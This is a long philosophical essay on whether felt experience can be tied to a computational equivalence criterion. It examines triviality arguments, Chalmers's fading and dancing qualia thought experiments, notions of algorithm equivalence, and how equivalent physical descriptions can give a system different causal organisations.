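# Computational Equivalence as a Criterion for When Qualia Occur

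## The question and the argument in outline

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Most people who write about them accept that a person's qualia depend on the brain, but disagree about which features of the brain matter. Computational functionalism is the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind or an experience. If it is true, neurons matter only for the computation they carry out, and a machine of silicon or brass that carried out the same computation would have the same qualia.

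That view assumes there is a fact about which computations a physical system carries out, which critics have doubted for more than forty years. People can describe the same physical system in many equally accurate ways that seem to imply different computations, and nothing in the physics seems to favour one of them. This is harmless for a pocket calculator, because the people who make and use it decide what its states stand for. But whether someone is in pain does not seem to depend on how anyone describes them.

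### Brass and arithmetic

The physical state of a system is its complete physical condition at a given moment, including where its parts are, how they are moving and how hot they are. A description is a choice of variables and equations that captures how those states change. Two descriptions are equivalent when each translates into the other without loss and both make the same predictions. For example, a description of a falling stone in feet is equivalent to one in metres.

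A computation is first of all a mathematical object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* distinguishes abstract computation, which mathematicians study mostly without considering hardware, from concrete computation, which happens in physical systems such as computers and brains. One of the simplest abstract machines is the finite-state automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each state and input. Many automata also produce an output at each step.

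The units wheel of an old mechanical adding machine has ten positions, and a crank turns it by zero to nine notches. If we ignore the carrying of tens, the matching automaton has ten states and ten inputs, both numbered 0 to 9. Input *m* takes it from state *n* to the last digit of *n* + *m*. For example, input 4 takes it from state 8 to state 2.

The wheel is a piece of brass at a certain angle and contains no numbers. A mapping connects the brass with the arithmetic by assigning the states of a physical system to the states of an abstract computation. Here, one angle of the wheel stands for 0, the next stands for 1, and one notch of the crank also stands for 1. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, defines an adding device in terms of such a mapping. A system adds if there is a mapping from its physical states to numbers under which going into the state for *n*, and then into the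 state for *m*, causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. Egan also remarks that "mappings are cheap", and painting different numerals on the wheel would be enough to give it a new one.

Suppose someone repaints the wheel and the crank so that the digits run backwards, with 9 where 0 was. The mechanism still moves exactly as before, so if the wheel starts at the old 2 and the crank turns it by the old 3, it stops at the old 5. But those positions are now labelled 7, 6 and 4, and the last digit of 7 + 6 is 3. Under the new labels, the wheel computes *n* + *m* + 1 instead of *n* + *m*.

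A defender of computation can answer that the two readings differ only in the names of the states, and that without the names the automaton is the same. That seems right, so repainting alone gives the argument little support. Grouping the states gives it more, because it produces a different automaton. If we call positions 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 "even" and the rest "odd", and group the inputs the same way, the wheel becomes a two-state automaton that changes state on an odd input and stays put on an even one. The wheel implements both this automaton and the original, which differ however their states are named. A push-button lamp that has nothing to do with addition also implements the two-state automaton.

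Implementation is the relation between a physical system and a computation that it really carries out. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, holds that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. The ten-position wheel must therefore meet a hundred conditions, one for each pair of position and input. For each pair, the wheel must reliably move to the right position, even if nobody ever tries that pair. This is the counterfactual condition, which requires a mapping to hold also for states and inputs that could have occurred but did not.

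### The criterion and the five premises

Two systems are computationally equivalent when they carry out the same computation at a stated level of detail, which may be their outputs, their algorithm or their causal organisation. The equivalence criterion, which this report examines, is the claim that a system has a given quale exactly when it implements a computation equivalent to a specified one. Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, quotes the phrase "computationally equivalent" from Ned Block, who imagined logic gates built from voltages and others built from cats, mice and cheese, and held that the gates are equivalent in this sense although they work in different ways. The criterion has little in common, apart from the name, with Stephen Wolfram's "principle of computational equivalence", a conjecture that nearly all natural processes that are not obviously simple are equally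 sophisticated as computations.

"Exactly when" means that the specified computation is both sufficient and necessary for pain of that kind. Chalmers defends only the sufficiency claim, that the right computational structure is enough for having a mind, which he calls computational sufficiency. The objection also applies to this weaker claim, because a sufficient condition is of little use if there is no fact about whether a system meets it.

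The objection has five premises.

1. A quale occurs exactly when a system implements a certain computation.
2. Which computations a system implements depends on the description of the system and on the mapping.
3. A physical system has many equivalent descriptions, and no physical fact ranks one above the others.
4. Those descriptions disagree about which computations the system implements.
5. Whether a quale occurs does not depend on a description.

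If premises 2, 3 and 4 are true, then whether a brain implements the computation for pain depends on a choice of description that no physical fact determines. Premise 1 then implies that whether the pain occurs depends on the same choice, which premise 5 rules out. So the criterion by itself does not determine whether the pain occurs. Either something must be added to it or one of the premises must be rejected.

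*Computation*, a wiki article from the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, makes a similar but shorter argument. What a process computes, and even whether it computes anything, seems to depend on how another system uses it. Consciousness does not depend on such use, so a way of analysing consciousness must not depend on it either, which rules out computation, at least the standard digital kind. The article concludes that standard computation is the wrong tool for deciding whether a system is conscious at all. That conclusion is stronger than the five premises support, since they leave room for repairing the criterion.

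The argument relies heavily on what "depends" means in premise 2. Chalmers's definition of implementation begins with the words "there is a mapping", so an object implements a computation if at least one suitable mapping exists. Whether one exists is a matter of fact even if there are many, just as whether any key opens a lock is a matter of fact even if several do. Chalmers grants that there is "no canonical mapping" from a physical object to *the* computation it performs, but still holds that whether the object implements a given computation is entirely objective. On this view, if one person reads the brass wheel as a ten-state adder and another reads it as a two-state switch, both are right, because the wheel implements both computations.

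So premise 4 needs more support than the existence of different mappings. Its defenders can argue either that the conditions on an acceptable mapping are so weak that practically everything meets them, or that the conditions themselves depend on a particular description. The second argument looks more promising. For complex computations, Chalmers requires that the parts of the computation correspond to separate parts of the physical system. But a division into parts is a factorisation, a way of dividing a system's possible states into separate variables, and equivalent descriptions may divide the same system differently. If they do, and if no division is the correct one, then whether an acceptable mapping exists could depend on the description.

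Chalmers (1996) comes close to conceding premises 3 and 5 in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, a paper written against this style of objection. Some readers had complained that Hilary Putnam's argument about rocks relies on "unnatural" physical states, constructed for the purpose. Chalmers does not make that complaint and looks for the fault in Putnam's argument elsewhere. He writes that there does not seem to be an objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support the complaint, and that the line would have to be objective "if having a mind is to be an objective matter".

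### How much does a rock compute?

Critics of computational functionalism have argued for two rather different things, and replies to one often miss the other.

The strong version is that every physical object implements every computation, or nearly every one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this unlimited pancomputationalism and gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun, which passes through the temperatures *T*, *T* + 1, *T* + 2 and *T* + 3. If we map the first and third temperatures to 0 and the second and fourth to 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, just as a NOT gate does when its output feeds back into its input. If such a mapping is enough for implementation, a long enough series of changes in any object will match any series of computational states. Under the equivalence criterion, every rock would then have every quale. Arguments that everything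 implements everything are called triviality arguments, because if they are right, saying that a brain computes something doesn't distinguish it from any other object.

The rock is a weak case, though, because it fails the counterfactual condition. If it were at temperature *T* in the evening, it would cool. Most philosophers who have worked on implementation think some condition of this sort is the right response, but they disagree about which one.

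On the modest version, a system implements several computations, and nothing determines which of them is *the* computation it performs. The brass wheel is an example, and so is Chalmers's own desktop computer, which ran a text editor and a clock program at once. Stricter conditions on mappings do not remove this ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that a moderately complex system satisfies indefinitely many computational descriptions, since a modeller can represent a brain or a galaxy with larger or smaller cells, longer or shorter time steps, and different formalisms.

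Chalmers thinks the modest version is not a problem for qualia, because very few systems will still implement a rich computation, and it does not matter if those systems also implement simpler ones. Shagrir disagrees. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, he studies cases in which one system implements several automata at once, and argues that they undermine computational sufficiency. If a brain-sized object implements two automata, each sufficient for a different mind, then it has two minds, which is strange but determinate. The modest version leads to indeterminacy only if we also require the system to have a single set of qualia, the set belonging to the computation it is really performing.

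### What a computationalist can give up or add

One response is to add a rule that selects among mappings. Anderson and Piccinini's *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* proposes that a physical state may stand for a computational state only if it carries exactly the same information about the course of the computation. The warming rock fails again, because its temperature shows which 0 in the series the current state is, and the computational state 0 doesn't carry that information. Any rule of this kind answers premise 3 only if it has a basis in the physics. If someone adopts a rule because they like its implications for minds, it is an extra law about minds and needs to be defended as one.

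Another option is to accept all the mappings, which removes the need to choose among them. A system then has the qualia that go with every computation it implements under any acceptable mapping. The consequences depend on how many mappings are acceptable. If the strong version is right, every stone is in both agony and bliss, but if only the modest version is right, the worst consequence may be that one brain contains some unexpected additional minds.

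Others deny premise 5. Brian Tomasik, a co-founder of the Foundational Research Institute, which works on reducing suffering, holds that consciousness is a category into which people sort physical processes, as they sort things under "life" or "table". He thinks its boundaries are "up to us to define". Someone who believes this can comfortably accept the other four premises, because on this view there is no further fact about which the descriptions could conflict. Many people will find this response the hardest to believe when they think about their own pain. The Qualia Research Institute acknowledges in its article that its argument works only for realists about consciousness.

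The remaining possibility is to drop premise 1 and look for a different psychophysical law, which is a law of nature that determines which physical or computational conditions come with which experiences. A law stated directly in physical quantities would not need a mapping to an abstract machine, but it would still have to hold under every equivalent description of those quantities, a property called invariance.

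### From a pail of water to 2026

An early form of the worry is Ian Hinckfuss's pail of water, which William Lycan described in print in 1981. So much happens among the water's molecules that they might, by chance, briefly run a human program. In 1988 Putnam, who had himself proposed one of the first accounts of what it is to implement a computation, offered a proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite-state automaton without inputs and outputs. Soon afterwards Searle told the American Philosophical Association that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, and argued further that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". In 2011 a LessWrong user called dfranke posted *Eight questions for computationalists*, which asks what the statement "the machine computed 2+2" implies about the machine's physical state before, during and after the event. One reader's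 answer relied on an "interpretation" that links the data with the numbers, which is what is in dispute. Johnson (2017), in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, used the problem against Tomasik's group, arguing that a shaken bag of popcorn has simulated a person being tortured on some readings of the kernels but not on others. Between 2023 and 2025 the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica rebuilt the argument using the symmetries of physical law. In March 2026 Lerchner, in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argued that computation is a "mapmaker-dependent description", and that a conscious AI would be conscious because of its physical constitution and never because of its program. *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects as absurd the idea that machine consciousness is impossible and tries to locate the flaws in Lerchner's reasoning.

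## Kinds of computational equivalence and the case for tying qualia to them

Two systems can carry out the same computation at one level of detail and different computations at a finer one. The equivalence criterion is therefore incomplete until it names a level. There are four main grades of equivalence, from coarse to fine:

- Same outputs: the systems give the same output for every input.
- Same algorithm: they also reach their outputs by the same method.
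- Same state-transition structure: their states pair off one to one, and paired states always lead to paired states when the input is the same.
- Same causal organisation: their parts pair off too, and each part depends on the other parts in the same way as its partner does.

### The parity of three bits

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. A lookup table can give the parity with eight rows, one for each possible input. A running total takes the bits one at a time and needs only a switch that starts at "even" and flips whenever a 1 comes in. The switch's final position is the answer. A circuit can compute the parity with two gates, each of which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The first gate takes the first two bits, and the second takes the first gate's output and the third bit.

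All three devices give the same outputs, but the table looks up each answer instead of working it out. A parity table for *n* bits needs 2ⁿ rows, while the running total needs only one switch however many bits there are. For 300 bits, the table would need about 10⁹⁰ rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The running total and the circuit arguably share an algorithm, since both find the parity of the first two bits and then combine it with the third. Their state-transition structures differ, because the running total takes three steps and has to store a value between them, while the circuit receives all three bits at once. The circuit's structure also depends on what counts as a step. If a step is long enough for both gates to settle, the circuit goes straight from input to output, and its state-transition structure is the same as the lookup table's.

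Two devices can also match state for state and still differ in how their parts interact. Suppose counters A and B each count incoming 1s from 0 to 3 and return to 0 on the fourth. Each stores its count in a left and a right switch, but they use different codes.

| Count | Counter A (left, right) | Counter B (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | off, off | off, off |
| 1 | off, on | off, on |
| 2 | on, off | on, on |
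| 3 | on, on | on, off |

When a 1 arrives at counter A, the right switch flips, and the left switch also flips if the right one was on. When a 1 arrives at counter B, the left switch takes the right one's previous position, and the right switch takes the opposite of the left one's previous position. Both counters cycle through four states, so they are the same finite-state automaton. But in counter A the left switch never affects the right one, while in counter B each switch affects the other. A copy of counter A made from water valves would therefore have the same causal organisation as counter A, but counter B does not.

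### When are two algorithms the same?

Sameness of algorithm is the hardest of the four to define. The logician Richard Shore asked for a precise rule to distinguish programs that express the same algorithm from those that merely compute the same function. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such rule exists. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while the modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Most mathematicians call both Euclid's algorithm, yet the subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned to divide can use it. Blass and colleagues think the right answer depends on the purpose. Two programs that need different amounts of memory may count as different to someone programming a small device but not to someone proving a theorem.

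They also turn one algorithm into a very different one through steps that each seem too small to matter. The first program walks down a tree of 63 yes-or-no questions, asking six of them to reach a result. The last program collects all 63 answers at once and looks up the result in a table with 2⁶³ entries. The programs in between collect the first *k* answers at once, use a table for those, and walk the rest of the way down the tree. Each step only raises *k* by one, but together the steps replace working out an answer with looking it up.

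Other attempts leave a similar gap. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, describes one extreme on which every program is its own algorithm and another on which all programs for the same function are the same algorithm, and he calls the choice between such notions "really a subjective decision". *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) defines a relation for programs that turn bits into bits, as parity programs do, but claims only that it fits intuition "to a reasonable degree". Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, defines a distance between programs instead of a yes-or-no relation. A chain of rewriting rules turns one program into another, and no rule may change what any program computes. A rule's complexity is the length of its shortest description, and the distance is the smallest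 possible value, across all such chains, of the complexity of the chain's most complex rule. Doubrovinski proves that, for every function, these distances have no upper limit. A criterion for qualia based on them would still need a cut-off for counting two programs as equivalent.

This is a problem for a theory of pain if premise 5 is true, but not for computer scientists, who can choose whichever notion suits their work.

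### Behaviour, states or parts

Sameness of outputs is a precise notion, but few defenders of the criterion want to rely on it. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a giant lookup table, and many people doubt that such a machine would have a mind. Chalmers cites these machines as a reason not to base a theory of mind on behaviour, and adds that two systems with the same behavioural dispositions could still differ mentally.

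Whether states or parts matter is more controversial. Ganesh (2020), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, discusses an eight-state tollbooth counter that Sara Walker and Jake Hanson designed in two versions, one with feedback between its parts and one without. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another, can treat such versions differently. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) regards this as a defect and proposes that any measure of consciousness should give the same result for systems whose state-transition diagrams match. Ganesh defends this kind of functionalism, on which the state coded 100 in one version and the state coded 111 in the other are the same functional state and so should come with the same experience, if any. By this standard, counters A and B are equivalent.

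Ganesh also holds that two neural networks with the same outputs go through corresponding functional states, but this is not true of computing devices in general. The one-switch running total always gives the same parity as counter A, but its "odd" position corresponds to both count 1 and count 3, so their states do not match one to one.

### Organisational invariance

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) ties experience to functional organisation through his principle of organisational invariance. It holds that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical ones. Specifying a functional organisation means listing the components, their possible states, the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components,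 and the rules that give the outputs. What the components are made of does not matter. Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs if they share a functional organisation and are in corresponding states at the time. He needs the second condition because a sleeping twin could share a waking person's organisation but not their experiences.

An automaton whose states are lists of part-states can represent any organisation of this kind that has finitely many states. This makes the principle a claim about computation. Chalmers thinks experience carries over from one isomorph to another, though most properties do not. For example, he notes that if metal parts gradually replaced the parts of a stomach and kept its pattern of causes and effects, digestion would stop because no food would break down.

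Like computational sufficiency, the principle gives only half of the equivalence criterion. It is also a claim about the laws of nature in our world. Chalmers accepts that an isomorph without experience is conceivable, just as a world without relativity is.

Many people's intuitions go against the principle. Block imagined the population of China organised like a brain, Searle imagined water pipes organised the same way, and both found it absurd that such a system would be conscious. Chalmers answers that it seems just as odd for 10¹¹ neurons to produce consciousness, and yet they do. Since intuition can't settle the question, he offers two thought experiments, which he presents as plausibility arguments rather than proofs.

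### Fading qualia

Suppose the principle is false because isomorphs can lack experience altogether. Then there could be a functional isomorph of Chalmers, called Robot, that is made of silicon chips and feels nothing. Chalmers imagines a series of small steps from himself to Robot. A surgeon first replaces one neuron with a chip that has the same effects on its neighbours. The chip needs tiny converters because neurons communicate with electrical signals and chemicals. The surgeon then replaces an adjacent neuron and swaps the converters between the two chips for an ordinary digital connection. This continues until no neurons are left. The functional organisation and behaviour stay the same throughout.

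Somewhere in this series experience disappears, either all at once or gradually. If it disappears all at once, replacing one neuron can wipe out a whole field of vivid experience. Chalmers thinks this would require a discontinuity in the laws of nature unlike any we know of, at an arbitrary point.

If experience fades, someone in the middle of the series has faint experiences. Chalmers calls him Joe and puts him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise and his throbbing headache, just as Chalmers would. But he sees only a tepid pink, he hears only a distant rumble, and his head barely hurts. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds it far more plausible that experience does not fade, in which case Robot is conscious too.

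The argument assumes that experience cannot vanish at a single step and that a rational conscious being is generally right about its own experience. It also assumes that beliefs depend on functional organisation, since otherwise Joe might realise what was happening to him. It does not assume that silicon neurons are possible. If only a neuron can do a neuron's job, there are no silicon isomorphs, and the principle does not apply to silicon.

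Other writers often state the argument more simply. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction, where replacing one neuron makes no difference, so replacing all of them makes none. That version resembles the old paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never stops it from being a heap. Chalmers's version is better because he allows that many small changes could add up to a large one, and objects instead to what Joe would have to be like halfway through the replacement.

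### Dancing qualia

The fading argument shows at most that a silicon isomorph has some experience. The isomorph might still see blue where Chalmers sees red. The systems between the two could see intermediate colours and be right about every difference they noticed, so none of them would be wrong about their experience in the way Joe is.

Suppose, then, that the isomorph does see blue. Chalmers builds the same series and looks at the systems whose brains are 10 percent silicon, 20 percent, and so on. Ten steps from red to blue can't all be too small to notice, so two systems in the series differ in no more than a tenth of their make-up and yet have noticeably different experiences. Let one of them be Chalmers and the other be Bill.

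The surgeon now puts a copy of Bill's silicon circuit into Chalmers's head, next to the neural circuit that does the same job, and adds a switch that connects one or the other to the rest of the brain. An apple looks red to Chalmers when the neural circuit is connected. With the silicon circuit connected, he is the same as Bill in every relevant respect, and the apple looks blue. If someone flips the switch back and forth, the apple he sees changes between red and blue.

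But he cannot notice the change, because both circuits affect the rest of his brain in the same way. He says and judges exactly what he would have if nobody had touched the switch. Chalmers thinks this is absurd, because a rational person who is paying attention should be able to notice so great a change. He adds that if such changes were possible, they might already be happening to all of us, since the molecules in a brain change constantly while its functions stay the same.

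This argument works only if a single subject is present both before and after the switch, an attentive, rational subject can notice any large change in experience, and noticing depends on functional organisation. Chalmers admits that the argument does not rule out differences in experience so slight that a few unnoticeable steps would cover them, or differences at the edge of attention. He also admits that it leaves open whether qualia depend on a system's speed or distant past, which the switch does not vary.

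He also suggests that someone could in principle perform the experiment, and that it would be hard to seriously dispute the subject's report of a constant red. But the report would be weak evidence, because the set-up guarantees it whether or not the experience changes.

### Can someone be as wrong as Joe?

Searle imagined the replacement differently, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. As the chips go in, the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. He knows what is happening but can do nothing about it. Chalmers replies that the patient's brain could not form this new belief, because the remaining neurons behave as they always did and the chips behave like the neurons they replaced. That seems a good reply, unless beliefs can change without any change in how the brain functions.

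Real patients can be badly wrong about their experience. People with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers sets such cases aside because the patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe's works as well as anyone's. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports Block's objection that this begs the question. Joe's introspection is failing completely, which looks like a malfunction, and Chalmers can deny that it is one only by assuming that malfunctions always show up in functional organisation. Block seems to be right, but his objection does not make Joe any less strange, and Mogensen would not be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

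Some theories of vision make Joe easier to accept. In Victor Lamme's theory, activity in a small region at the back of the brain can produce a visual experience by itself, even if the rest of the brain cannot report it. Healthy people could then have experiences they cannot introspect, which would greatly weaken the premise about accurate self-knowledge.

### Abrupt and borderline endings

Sebastián and Martínez try to show that experience could stop suddenly without any break in the laws of nature. In their model, which Mogensen describes, the vividness *H* of an experience changes at the rate *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵, where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. When *L* is 0, vividness can rest at 1. As *L* falls to −¼, that resting value falls to about 0.71. If *L* falls any further, the only resting value is 0, and the experience ends. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason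 to think vividness follows such an equation. He also points out that even in this model *H* passes continuously through the values between 0.71 and 0.

His own defence of sudden loss uses an analogy. If someone keeps writing out a sentence about bright yellow socks in fainter and fainter pencil, the socks in the sentence stay bright yellow until it can no longer be read. Perhaps the physical basis of an experience can likewise degrade while what it represents stays vivid to the end.

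Mogensen also describes a way to avoid both fading and sudden loss. Suppose that an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that it is still *brain* activity, just as a bronze statue becomes less clearly a bronze as gold gradually replaces the original metal. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the full, vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, so he has no faint experience to be wrong about.

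To make this work, Mogensen has to assume that the parts of a brain-wide pattern are conscious only because they belong to the whole. Otherwise the surgeon could replace just the neurons that handle vision, and Joe would lose his visual experiences but keep the others, without noticing the loss. Chalmers cannot easily object to this assumption, because he accepts a similar holism, with caveats. He can still object to the vagueness, since he shares the common intuition that there is always a fact about whether someone is conscious. But anyone who thinks that consciousness is a form of brain activity has a reason to reject that intuition, because what counts as brain activity is vague.

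### A change that nobody experiences

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) argue in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* that the dancing argument confuses a change of experience with an experience of change. They call the person with the neural circuit CarboBob and the person with the silicon circuit SiliBob. CarboBob sees an apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue, but to experience the difference SiliBob would have to remember the red. Remembering a colour plausibly uses some of the same machinery as seeing it, and here that machinery is in the circuit that the switch replaces. So SiliBob remembers the apple as blue, and as far as he can tell its colour never changed.

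This is a strong objection, but it faces a difficulty whether or not CarboBob and SiliBob are the same person. If they are, he is now wrong about what he saw a second ago, and each flip of the switch changes how he remembers it. If they are different people, he is not wrong about his own past, but replacing part of a brain has produced a new person. Chalmers keeps the replaced circuit small partly to avoid suggesting this. Van Heuveln and colleagues reply that one can reasonably distinguish people by their material or by their organisation, so neither side can appeal to personal identity without begging the question. Chalmers once considered the dancing qualia argument the stronger of the two, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers has since changed his mind.

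### Parts chosen in advance

Even if both arguments succeed, they assume throughout, without justification, that the relevant parts of the brain are neurons, which the surgeon replaces, and that certain states of those neurons are the ones that matter. Chalmers acknowledges that a system has functional organisation at many levels, depending on how finely we divide it. Even the two hemispheres probably count as an organisation with two components.

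He answers that the relevant level is one fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. For the brain, the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and a coarser level might be too. But this requirement sets only a minimum, so more than one level can meet it. A description that treats the whole brain as one component with an astronomical number of states also determines its behaviour. The same problem arises with counters A and B. They are functional isomorphs if each is described as a single component with four states, but not if each is described as a pair of switches.

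A defender could say that the replacements show which details matter. If experience survives when chips replace neurons, then the chemistry inside a neuron matters only through its effects on other neurons. That would count against the view that silicon cannot be conscious, but it would not help with ways of dividing the brain that cut across neurons.

Counter B also illustrates this. Someone could track its left switch and whether its two switches differ, instead of tracking the left and right switches. As the count goes from 0 to 3, the left switch is off, off, on, on, and the answer to "do they differ?" is no, yes, no, yes. This is counter A's code, and the new variables follow counter A's rules. So counter B has its own organisation under one division into variables and counter A's under the other, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

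The replacement arguments therefore support only the conclusion that experience follows organisation once we have agreed on how to divide the brain into parts. A technician can replace the right-hand switch, but cannot replace the fact that the two switches differ. This may be a good reason to treat the switches as the real parts, but the replacement arguments assume it without defending it.

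## How one physical system can have many equivalent descriptions

Counter B has two equivalent descriptions that give it different causal organisations. Physicists often encounter such pairs, and in some of them the descriptions differ over far more than two switches.

Premise 3 claims that a physical system has many equivalent descriptions and that no physical fact ranks one above the others. The first claim is easy to show, but the second is harder, and physicists and philosophers still disagree about it.

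### What a translation has to preserve

De Haro and Cinti (2025), in *Dualities in Physics*, break a physical theory into a set of states, a set of quantities that have values in those states, and a dynamics, which is the rule for how the system changes. A duality, in their sense, is a translation between two theories that meets three conditions:

- It pairs the states of the two theories one to one, and the quantities too.
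- Paired quantities have the same value in paired states.
- Letting the system change and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then letting it change.

De Haro and Butterfield (2019) use much the same definition in *On Symmetry and Duality* and admit that it is weak enough to have countless examples.

The first condition ensures that no information is lost, and the other two ensure that the predictions match. None of them requires the two descriptions to divide the system into the same parts. A quantity that belongs to one part in the first description may depend on several parts in the second. So two equivalent descriptions can differ in what the parts are, which parts interact, and even how many dimensions space has.

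Two theories can translate perfectly into each other and still describe different things. Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, points out that the mathematics of a pollen grain jittering in a fluid also applies to stock prices. Replacing "position" with "price" throughout turns a theory of pollen grains into a theory of stocks. This problem doesn't arise when we start with one system and define new variables from the old ones, as in the next two examples.

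### A swap that is also a controlled-NOT

Suppose two bits, *a* and *b*, swap values at each step. Let *s* = *a* XOR *b*, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who knows *s* and *a* can work out *b*, since *b* = *s* XOR *a*, so the pair (*s*, *a*) carries the same information as the pair (*a*, *b*).

Swapping two bits does not change whether they differ, so *s* stays fixed. The new *a* is the old *b*, which equals *s* XOR *a*. So *a* keeps its value when *s* is 0 and flips when *s* is 1. Computer scientists call this operation a controlled-NOT gate, with *s* as the control and *a* as the target.

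| *a*, *b* now | *a*, *b* next | *s*, *a* now | *s*, *a* next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Each row shows one physical state in both sets of variables. The four rows cover every possible state, so both descriptions meet the counterfactual condition. But the two descriptions differ in which variables affect which. In the swap, each bit's next value depends only on the other bit. In the controlled-NOT, *s* affects *a* and nothing affects *s*.

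Whether this is a different computation depends on the level of description. In both descriptions, two states map to themselves and the other two map to each other, so the four-state automaton is the same. In general, a translation that pairs states one to one and preserves the dynamics cannot alter the state-transition structure. Grouping the brass wheel's positions into even and odd did alter it, but that grouping discards information, so it isn't an equivalent description. Anyone who ties qualia to state-transition structure alone, as Ganesh does, can therefore answer this part of the objection.

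Chalmers can't use that answer, because he also wants the parts to match. He could accept that the system implements both gates, but he would still have to decide whether *s* and *a* count as separate parts. The table doesn't show where anything is, so it can't support the natural reply that *a* and *b* are in different places while *s* is not in any particular place. An engineer could build a device with the same table but with one switch for *s* and another for *a*, and then *b* would be the variable without a location.

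### Counting the divisions

Dividing a system's states into bits is a kind of factorisation. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) defines a factorisation as a collection of ways of sorting the states into groups, such that if you choose one group from each sorting, exactly one state is in all the chosen groups.

Four states can be split into two pairs in three ways, and any two of these splits define two bits, so there are three factorisations into bits. In the swap example, the states can be split by *a*, by *b* or by *s*. Using *a* and *b* gives the swap, while using *s* with either of the others gives a controlled-NOT. The counters also have three factorisations, two with counter A's organisation and one with counter B's.

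A system with eight states can be divided into three bits in 840 ways. There are 8! = 40,320 ways to label the eight states with the strings 000 to 111. Many of these labellings describe the same division, because it doesn't matter which order the bits come in (3! = 6 orders) or which value of each bit we call 0 (2³ = 8 choices). Dividing 40,320 by 48 gives 840. *Automorphisms of decompositions* (Hannan and Harding, 2013) proves a formula for any prime number of values, which gives the same result. For four bits, the formula gives 54,486,432,000. For 300 bits, the number of divisions has more than 10⁹² digits.

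Garrabrant also counts divisions into variables with more than two values. Eight states have 1,681 factorisations: the 840 into three bits, another 840 into a two-valued and a four-valued variable, and one into a single eight-valued variable. Seven states have only one factorisation, into a single seven-valued variable, because seven is prime.

Most of the 840 divisions would turn a simple rule into a messy one, which may be a reason to prefer the others. But a criterion whose result depends on the division needs a way to choose among all 840, and simplicity will not always single one out. The swap and the controlled-NOT, for example, are about equally simple.

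### Two masses or two oscillators

Two unit masses sit in a row between two walls, joined to the walls and to each other by three identical springs. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are their distances from rest, and the springs have unit stiffness, then

*x*₁″ = −2*x*₁ + *x*₂

*x*₂″ = −2*x*₂ + *x*₁

where the two marks stand for acceleration. Each mass feels a pull that depends on where the other one is.

Let *u* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *v* = *x*₁ − *x*₂. Adding the two equations gives *u*″ = −*u*, and subtracting the second from the first gives *v*″ = −3*v*. Each new equation describes a single, independent oscillator, with a squared frequency of 1 for *u* and 3 for *v*. We can recover the masses' positions from *u* and *v*, since *x*₁ = (*u* + *v*)/2 and *x*₂ = (*u* − *v*)/2.

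Suppose someone pulls the first mass aside by one unit, holds the second at rest, and lets both go. In the first description, energy passes through the middle spring, so the second mass starts to swing as the first slows down. In the second description, *u* and *v* both start at 1, and each keeps oscillating without gaining or losing energy. The two descriptions therefore have different causal organisations, since the masses constantly affect each other but *u* and *v* never interact.

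Physicists do not always treat variables like *u* and *v* as less real than the masses, or as just a trick for solving the equations. For example, they explain how a crystal carries heat mainly in terms of its collective vibrations, and they call the smallest units of those vibrations particles. The independence of *u* and *v* also depends on the springs. If the springs became stiffer as they stretched, *u* and *v* would affect each other, but the two descriptions would still be equivalent.

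### When only the notation changes

Newton's mechanics describes the masses by the forces on them. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange published a version that starts instead from a single quantity, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. For the two masses this is

½(*x*₁′² + *x*₂′²) − ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²)

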